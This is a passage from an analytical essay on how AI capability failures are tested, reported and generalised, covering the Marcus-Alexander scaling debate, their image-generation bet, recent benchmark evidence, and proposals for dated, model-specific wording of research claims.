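Marcus gives the best-known version of this argument in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He wrote that language models have no "cognitive models of the world" and will remain weak at understanding it unless developers combine them with symbolic systems, which work with explicit facts and rules. He regards the models' failures as evidence for this but not proof.

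#### Does the failure show a missing mechanism?

A wrong answer alone is weak evidence for the first premise, because any of the six causes above could have produced it. Alexander made a similar point by putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old girl. She got 73% right, and GPT-3 got 63%. Nobody would conclude that she lacked a part of the brain that adults have, and Alexander thought she was using the same processes as an adult, only less well. The comparison shows that a mediocre score doesn't by itself imply a missing mechanism, though she was only one child and a model could get the same score in a completely different way.

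There is more reason to think a weakness is lasting when the system's design is known to lack something the task needs. In October 2025, researchers gave six AI agents simulated freelance projects, and the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* reports that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped to run the test, pointed out that such agents have no long-term memory and can't keep learning from experience. A fixed snapshot of a model doesn't change as it works, but that doesn't show how many of the projects failed for this reason, or that only a new kind of model could solve the problem. On ARC-AGI-3, two settings that preserved a model's reasoning and summarised its history nearly tripled its score, so the surrounding software can partly make up for the missing memory.

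#### Can more training supply it?

Alexander argued against the second premise by pointing out that larger models kept doing better. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as GPT-2 and made fewer of the mistakes Marcus had collected. If one model solves 20% of all reasoning problems and the next solves 40%, Alexander asked, why couldn't a later one solve them all? The question is fair, but a rising score can also level off before it reaches 100%. Marcus thought the larger models were just matching patterns from more text.

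Alexander and Marcus gave probabilities that were closer than their essays suggest. Alexander gave a 40% chance that the first artificial general intelligence would need no further paradigm shift (a fundamentally new approach). Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), gave a 90% chance that AI needed one. Both therefore thought new ideas would probably be necessary, and disagreed mainly about how confident to be.

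#### Will the successors fail too?

The conclusion also assumes that successors will differ only in having more training of the same kind. Developers have since added reasoning modes, reinforcement learning and tools. Marcus said in 2022 that he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system with a memory for explicit statements. Some of today's products arguably come close to that. Their successes are therefore compatible with his claim about scaling alone, but anyone who used the argument to predict that future AI products would fail was still wrong.

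OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited the result as a reminder that frontier models are "not close to AGI" and struggle with problems that people find easy. In July 2025, Marcus also cited poor scores on the test as evidence of a continuing weakness. In September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* listed the two models at 95% and 90%. The post may still be right that frontier models aren't artificial general intelligence, but their ARC-AGI-2 scores no longer support that view.

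### Examples and classes of error

In *My Bet*, Alexander wrote that each failure Marcus had published disappeared within a year or two. This was slightly too strong at the time, since the newer GPT-3 still failed some of the prompts, although GPT-4 later passed all of them. Alexander also granted that fixing these failures didn't refute Marcus's wider claim. He imagined an update to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, that stopped it from starting over when the user typed "Hello" mid-conversation. The update would fix a legitimate complaint, but ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence.

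Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he held that they still made every class of error he and Davis had identified in 2020: errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, errors in keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. He thought the important test was whether new questions of the same kinds still produced failures.

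Todd made a different complaint in February 2025. He said Marcus had listed failures that current models had already overcome. This doesn't refute the claim about classes either, because a critic could replace each outdated example with a new one. But the critic has to find those new examples, because errors that current models no longer make are not evidence that the class still exists.

The psychologist Steven Pinker considers two questions that people in this debate often confuse: whether scaling up language models is a good way to build better AI, and whether human language works the way these models do. He sees the failures that Marcus and Davis collected mainly as evidence on the second question. His other evidence includes the amount of training GPT-3 needed, which was half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three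 years. A future model could make none of GPT-3's mistakes and still learn in a way no child does. Pinker doubted that scaling would remove the mistakes, but his argument about human language doesn't depend on that, so quoting it as a prediction about what AI will be able to do confuses the two questions.

### Making the claim testable

The claim that a model still makes a certain kind of error is almost impossible to refute if critics can search for as long as they like. If a model gets 99% of common-sense questions right, someone who asks it 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed.

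To make the claim testable, the critic has to define the class of questions, and the score that would count as success, before seeing any answers. "Object tracking" is too vague, but "stories in which someone moves an object and the reader has to say where it is" would do. Someone else, or a program, then writes new questions that fit the definition and keeps them all, whether or not the model gets them right.

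Whether a model passes a test can depend on how many of its attempts must be correct. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave OpenAI's image generator 14 deliberately difficult prompts and looked at ten images for each. The model succeeded on five prompts (36%) if one fully correct image was enough, but on none if all ten had to be correct.

A sensible pass mark for text questions might be 90 out of 100. A model with a true success rate of 95% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 80% would pass less than 1% of the time. With only five questions and a pass mark of four, the weaker model would pass 74% of the time.

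Winoground, a benchmark that Marcus recommended in 2022, comes fairly close to this standard. A model has to match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". This same-words rule defines the class of problems, there are 1,600 items, and people score about 90%. None of the models tested by then had done much better than chance. As with any public test, though, confirming a later success would require new pairs.

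Some of the predictions in this debate are easier to test than others. Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard. Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a much larger GPT, with nothing else added, could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films, but he gave no pass mark. He later committed himself further in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Both say they agreed on odds of 10 to 1 and took the criteria from essays Marcus had already published.

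### The image-generation bet

Alexander's bet on image generators shows why all three conditions matter. In June 2022, DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. A commenter called Vitor thought that combining parts correctly, known as compositionality, required an internal model of the world and that a real solution would be about as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander expected ordinary progress to be enough.

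They bet $100 on five prompts, including a raven with a key in its mouth and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best image generator could draw at least three of the five scenes correctly "in every particular", with ten tries at each. The results are from Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), and his earlier posts:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judged by |
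|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Ten paid raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Five paid raters |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and the agreed judge |

#### The first settlement

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Alexander declared that he had won his bet, based on Imagen's pictures. Imagen would not generate pictures of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted the cat in a top hat, the llama and the farmer with a basketball as correct.

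Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, then had ten people grade the same pictures. The cat was the only picture that a majority accepted. The graders split evenly on the best llama picture, in which the bell looked like a globe, and nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. The company also asked people who hadn't seen the prompts to guess them from the pictures, and none of them described a bell on a tail. This was a good check because people who know a prompt tend to see what it asks for. Alexander withdrew his claim.

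Marcus objected to the design of the bet as well as to the grading. He argued that five prompts were too few, that ten tries per prompt were too generous, and that Alexander had tried several models and relied on the best one. The last complaint is weak, since the bet was about the best model available. The other two are valid if the aim is to show that a model has mastered compositionality. With ten tries per prompt, a model that drew each scene correctly in only 10% of its images would pass a given prompt 65% of the time and win the bet 77% of the time.

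The calculation assumes that all five prompts are equally hard, and they weren't. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) found that 11 of DALL-E 3's 50 images were correct, a success rate of 22%. Nine of those were for the cat prompt and two for the farmer prompt, so the model failed the bet because it got no correct images for the other three. Under the bet's rules, the cat and farmer prompts both simply counted as passes, but the full counts show that the model was nearly reliable on the cat and passed the farmer mostly by luck.

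#### What the 2025 result shows

In June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, a much better result than the bet required. The writer Gwern, whom both sides had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. A model with a 10% chance of drawing each scene correctly would get all five right only once in 100,000 attempts. But five successes in a row are still compatible with a success rate as low as 55%.

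The bet had a pass mark, but it was generous and came without detailed grading rules. The bet never defined a class of prompts beyond the five it used, and those had been public for three years. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the model had mastered compositionality. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He also reported that it correctly drew a new scene, a scientist holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, so it hadn't just memorised the five scenes from the bet.

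Marcus found about half a dozen failures in less than an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. His evidence would be stronger if he had said how many prompts he tried. Alexander reported that GPT-4o failed his own longer prompt, with a fox in lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person forgetting part of a long instruction after hearing it once.

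A limit on how many details the model can get right at once explains these results better than a complete inability to combine details. If the model gets each detail right 95% of the time, it will draw a scene with five details correctly 77% of the time and one with 15 details 46% of the time. A program could test this by generating random scene descriptions with more and more details and recording where the model's success rate drops. If the model couldn't combine details at all, it should do badly even on short descriptions whose meaning depends on word order.

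Vitor was therefore wrong about how hard these five prompts were. Alexander opened by describing the bet as a prediction that AI would "master" image compositionality, which was more than the test could show. Neither his result nor Marcus's counterexamples are much evidence about image generators released since.

### Old weaknesses in newer models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, partly because some weaknesses have disappeared while others have changed. When Queen and Zou retested old findings on newer models, most had weakened or largely disappeared, but some had not. If the cause of a weakness is unknown, the best guess is therefore that it will shrink, though it may persist.

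#### Planning and long projects

Models have improved quickly at some tasks that require planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. However, office work often lacks the fixed rules and clear result of a game.

AA-Briefcase tests models on office projects that would take several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A model could score this low while meeting most of the requirements. If each task had 20 independent requirements and the model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all of them on about 3%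 of tasks.

The kinds of error matter more here than the low score. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources. Someone who recorded only "fails at long projects" each year would see a lasting weakness, even though the reasons for failure had changed.

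#### Invented facts and hidden requirements

Simple factual errors seem to matter less than they used to. In November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* described Claude Fable 5.2 as still well behind people in important areas, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations. This is one experienced user's impression of one model, and Claude Opus 5 had been worse than its predecessor on such errors.

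ShellBench gives better evidence that models can keep making a type of error after they get its best-known example right. One of its tasks, like the car wash question, has a hidden requirement, which is that someone must pick up a child from school. Agents failed to allow for this in 79.5% of cases, although they were much newer than the chatbots that first failed the car wash question. The figure combines several models, and one task can't show how common such errors are.

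#### Sensitivity to wording and setup

Recent models can still lose an ability when the text around the question changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had perfect scores on the car wash question but mostly failed it inside a longer prompt. ShellBench found a similar effect when the software environment changed, with Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeding in 56% of attempts in one environment and 38.1% in another. The choice of model generally mattered more than the environment, but the environment mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones. If that holds generally, recording the configuration will remain at least as important as models improve.

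A weakness that one model overcame can also return in a later one. In November 2026, thezvi wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what the user wanted, a problem he had thought was over.

#### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in October 2026, when the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks across 11 tasks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the company's standard for employees on any task.

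Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can rise so much faster than performance at work. Models are tuned to popular tests. Benchmarks often compare new models with earlier AI rather than with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Real work also requires a model to find out what matters in a particular organisation.

The test is a fairer measure of lasting weakness than most, because Epoch AI chose tasks its staff really do and compared the results with a human standard. But a pass-or-fail result can hide progress. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, up from 65% for Fable 5.1 a month earlier. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, that is a large improvement, even though both models failed to meet the standard on every task. Two Claude models also reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

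Hong found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Some of this may be easy to fix. A tester could ask for five different ideas, or require a second draft, and see whether the grades improve. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which may be harder to fix. A model that can't recognise a better draft won't gain much from being told to revise, although a human editor could still help.

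## Wording a reported failure so that its scope is clear

Researchers can identify a model, test it carefully and still mislead people, because most readers see only a sentence about the study. As in the example of GPT-4o mini and clinical diagnosis, a headline can leave out the model's name even when the methods section gives it. Years later, another researcher may cite the result in the present tense, as if it described the systems then in use, and the claim is now false even though each writer changed it only slightly.

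### Old failures cited as current limits

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) collected examples from his own field, natural language processing, which studies software that handles human language. He first posted the paper as *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* and published it at a conference in 2022.

In 2017, Jia and Liang used a program to alter a reading test so that it fooled AI systems but not people. The best system they tested scored 81 out of 100 on the original test, but only 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019, a model called XLNet scored 69 and 77 on those versions, roughly halving the error rate. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper by Linzen cited the experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

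Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while the later DeBERTa got 96% right. Researchers could have run most of their BERT analyses on DeBERTa with little extra work, because the two models have nearly the same design. Anyone who reviews such papers will compare the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones, and may wrongly conclude that the successes aren't real.

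A claim's meaning can also change as people cite it. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if "meaning" is defined as the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but points out that it can't be used to predict how well a system will translate or answer questions, although several later papers cited it as though it could.

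Bowman's main worry is that researchers will lose credibility. Suppose a company screens job applications with a language model and finds that it works well. Researchers who tell the company that the model doesn't understand language will seem to be wrong, and the company may then ignore their accurate warning that the model is biased. Bowman adds that researchers who understate their field's progress waste effort on problems it has already solved and leave people less prepared for stronger systems.

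He asks anyone who reports a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current systems, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. The rule covers only failures because developers try to preserve successes in the next model and eliminate failures. Linzen could have followed it in one sentence by writing that an altered reading test fooled the best systems of 2017 and that newer systems made about half as many errors.

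Bowman presents underclaiming as an overreaction to hype, but academics also understate what existing systems can do for more ordinary reasons. Researchers presenting a new method benefit if existing ones look bad and the problem looks unsolved. Many academics also copy citations from earlier papers without checking whether they still apply. Both are common in fields with no hype to counter.

Some of Bowman's examples fit this explanation better than they fit his. One paper cited Bender and Koller to justify a new training technique, and people who want to dampen enthusiasm for AI seldom announce an improvement to it at the same time. The explanation works less well for papers that only analyse existing models, since they have no rival method to promote. A wrong citation misleads readers whatever the motive, but the motive affects the remedy. Warning researchers not to overreact to hype won't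 stop them from copying an old citation, but a reviewer who asks which model failed might.

### How common class-level claims are

Bowman chose most of his examples by hand, so they can't show how common the problem is. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class (95% confidence interval: 47.3% to 57.9%). The language model they used to classify the abstracts put only about 42% in this group. It missed about a quarter of the class-level abstracts in a sample that people had also labelled, so they adjusted the figure upwards. The result depends somewhat on who does the labelling, with one author's labels giving 50.2% and the other's 58.6%.

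The odds of a class-level conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. At that rate, a 50% share would grow to 55% after one year and 65% after three. The papers that people labelled show a similar rise, from 42.4% for 2022 to 2024 to 59.9% for 2025 and 2026, so the trend probably isn't an artifact of the language model's labelling.

The 52.5% includes optimistic conclusions as well as negative ones, and it doesn't measure how many claims were false. It also counts a claim based on many frontier models the same as one based on a single cheap model. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why authors generalise this way. Some may believe that one model represents the rest, some may be following the usual style of an abstract, and others may want attention. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't trace any claim from an abstract into a headline or policy document, so their audit can't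 show how often the wording misled anyone.

### How people generalise from an AI's mistake

Experiments suggest that many readers don't allow for differences between AI systems, which makes vague wording more harmful. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people in total. In one, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours of home care. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated another person. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

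A similar experiment with people from technology fields found about the same difference. In another, participants who scored higher on a 16-question test about AI generalised from the algorithm's failure as much as the others did. Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are.

They also tested whether a change in wording could reduce the effect. Telling some participants that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common, lowered the average rating for another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person.

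These algorithms calculated benefits, so people may react differently to failures by chatbots. A writer also couldn't honestly make the added statement about language models, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It would be fairer to name the model and its tier than to claim that other models have little in common with it.

People also generalise from a model's answer to one question to how it will do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people do this the "human generalization function". Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most estimates didn't change, so the researchers focused on pairs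 that seemed likely to change people's minds and collected 18,972 examples from 79 tasks.

One paper gives an example of how a better model can do worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects. If that user asks it equal numbers of questions on each, it will get a third of them wrong.

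Vafa and colleagues found signs that, when mistakes had serious consequences, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident in the larger models.

People also misjudge AI because they expect it to find the same things easy as they do. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports that people treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that the AI is bad in general. This inference is reasonable for a person, since someone who can't count 19 guests probably can't do calculus. But an AI that fails an easy task may still do well overall, and laboratory experiments showed that people can make poor choices about using AI as a result of this error.

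Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally unhelpful answers, those less like what users had expected reduced their trust in the chatbot and their use of it more. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

This may partly explain why the car wash question convinced so many people that AI can't reason. Someone who reports a silly mistake should therefore name the model and, if possible, mention how it did on harder questions of the same kind.

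### Reporting checklists

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test a named language model on a practical task. Most items ask for details such as the version, tier, tools and prompt, but two are about wording. The first is that authors have to state whether their claim is about the frontier, AI as people use it, or one tier. The second is that their conclusion has to match their evidence. A paper that tested only GPT-5.4 mini would fail the first if it presented the result as one about frontier AI.

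Under one proposed checklist, journals would reject a paper without review unless it gives the exact model version, the scope of the claim and, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. This would add about two sentences to most papers. The checklist's separate specification instead requires the version and the test date, and the two rules have not yet been reconciled. All four details seem worth requiring.

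Medical researchers already have a checklist called MI-CLEAR-LLM. In the audit that Gringras and Salahshoor cite, Ko and colleagues checked 159 medical papers against this checklist. Nearly all the papers (96.9%) gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt, 15.1% dealt with randomness in the answers and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. The audit didn't examine how authors framed their conclusions, so a paper could do well on it and still end with a claim about AI in general.

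### Claims that date quickly and slowly

Iacono argues that the age of a study matters less than the kind of claim its authors make. He sorts claims into four groups:

| Kind of claim | Examples | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|
| Capability or ranking | Scores, leaderboard positions, "AI cannot do this" | Quickly, after a major new model or a change in the setup |
| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, speed, cost | Quickly, when the product changes |
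| Pattern of errors | Types of mistake, effects of a prompt | It varies, and a pattern may outlast the score |
| Effects on people | Trust, learning, workflow | Often slowly |

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and GPT-5 solved 74.9%. The setups differed, so the newer model may not explain the whole increase, but a statement that AI fails most of these tasks would have become false within one generation. A finding that nurses ignore a chatbot when they are busy could stay true for much longer.

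Iacono calls the table "not a validated expiry schedule", and nobody has tested whether two reviewers would put the same claim in the same group. Even claims about people can become outdated quickly if they depend on what the model can do. For example, patients who distrust a chatbot that often invents facts may come to trust one that rarely does.

He recommends several practices for authors:

- They publish "Model Facts", a standard list of the model, dates, access route and settings.
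- They use dated wording, so that a particular model "achieved" a score on a particular date, instead of writing that language models "achieve" it.
- When a journal accepts the paper, they add a short note on newer models and which conclusions these might affect.
- If an important conclusion is likely to change, they rerun a small part of the test on a newer model and publish the result alongside the original.

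Iacono applied these rules to his own use of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. He couldn't report the exact build, which ChatGPT didn't show, or its default settings, which he hadn't recorded. A reviewer using a strict checklist could therefore fault authors for omitting details that a company hides from them.

For a partial rerun, Iacono suggests choosing difficult questions, borderline cases and important failures. That is a good way to find out whether a particular failure persists, but a new overall score requires a random sample of the original questions because of regression to the mean. Researchers don't yet know how well a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

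### One result in three versions

Suppose that in March 2026 researchers asked Quill 3 Mini, a fictional model and the cheapest its maker sells, which meals on each of 200 hospital menus were unsafe for a patient with a nut allergy. With reasoning and tools switched off, it got 124 menus (62%) right. Dietitians got 94% right.

| Version | Headline | Sentence in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneral | AI can't spot dangerous hospital meals | Large language models cannot identify unsafe meals for patients with allergies. |
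| Accurate but useless | Chatbot makes mistakes in food test | A language model made errors on some menus, and results may differ for other models or settings. |
| Accurate and informative | Low-cost AI model misjudged 38% of hospital menus in allergy test | In March 2026, Quill 3 Mini, its maker's cheapest model, judged 62% of 200 hospital menus correctly without reasoning or tools, compared with 94% for dietitians. |

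The second version is true, but it would also be true of almost any model on almost any test, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide anything. The third version gives readers the error rate, a human comparison and a reason not to apply the result to every AI system. In the headline, it is mostly the word "low-cost" that limits the claim, and it takes up hardly any space.

If the journal accepts the paper in November, the researchers could add: "In November 2026, the same maker's strongest model, Quill 4 Max, judged 35 of 40 randomly chosen menus correctly with reasoning on." That is 88%, but with only 40 menus the true rate could be from about 74% to 95%. The rerun therefore shows that the 62% is a poor guide to the stronger system, but not whether that system is as good as a dietitian.

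A later author could cite the study by writing that "a low-cost model misjudged 38% of menus in 2026, though a stronger one did better". This wording takes little more space than "AI can't identify unsafe meals", and it will still be true in 2030.

### What the remedies cost

Dating a claim takes almost no effort, and adding a note on newer models might take an hour. The cost of a rerun varies much more. At $8 per million input tokens, sending 200 menus of 2,000 tokens each to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $3.20, plus the charge for its answers. Long tasks that use tools can cost far more, and experts may have to grade every answer. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that if grants don't cover these fees, a few well-funded groups with close ties to industry may do most of the research on frontier models. They suggest that funders provide access, but they haven't estimated how much this would help.

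Journals could also delay papers indefinitely if they required each one to cover the newest model, because new models come out so often. Iacono considers a full rerun of the tests after every release costly, disruptive and often unnecessary. A reasonable compromise would be to require the note from everyone, and a partial rerun only when a paper's main conclusion is that AI can't do something important.

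Insisting on current models also gives people an easy way to dismiss any negative result. There will always be a newer model coming, so they can tell every critic to "try the newest model", and AI companies have an interest in doing so. The objection would often be wrong. When Queen and Zou retested 50 findings on newer models, 11 held or became stronger.

People who object that the study tested an old model should say which newer model they mean and why they expect it to do better, or run the test themselves. A report that Quill 4 Max got 35 of 40 menus right would be a useful reply to the study. The age of Quill 3 Mini is a reason to run a new test, but it isn't evidence of how that test would turn out.
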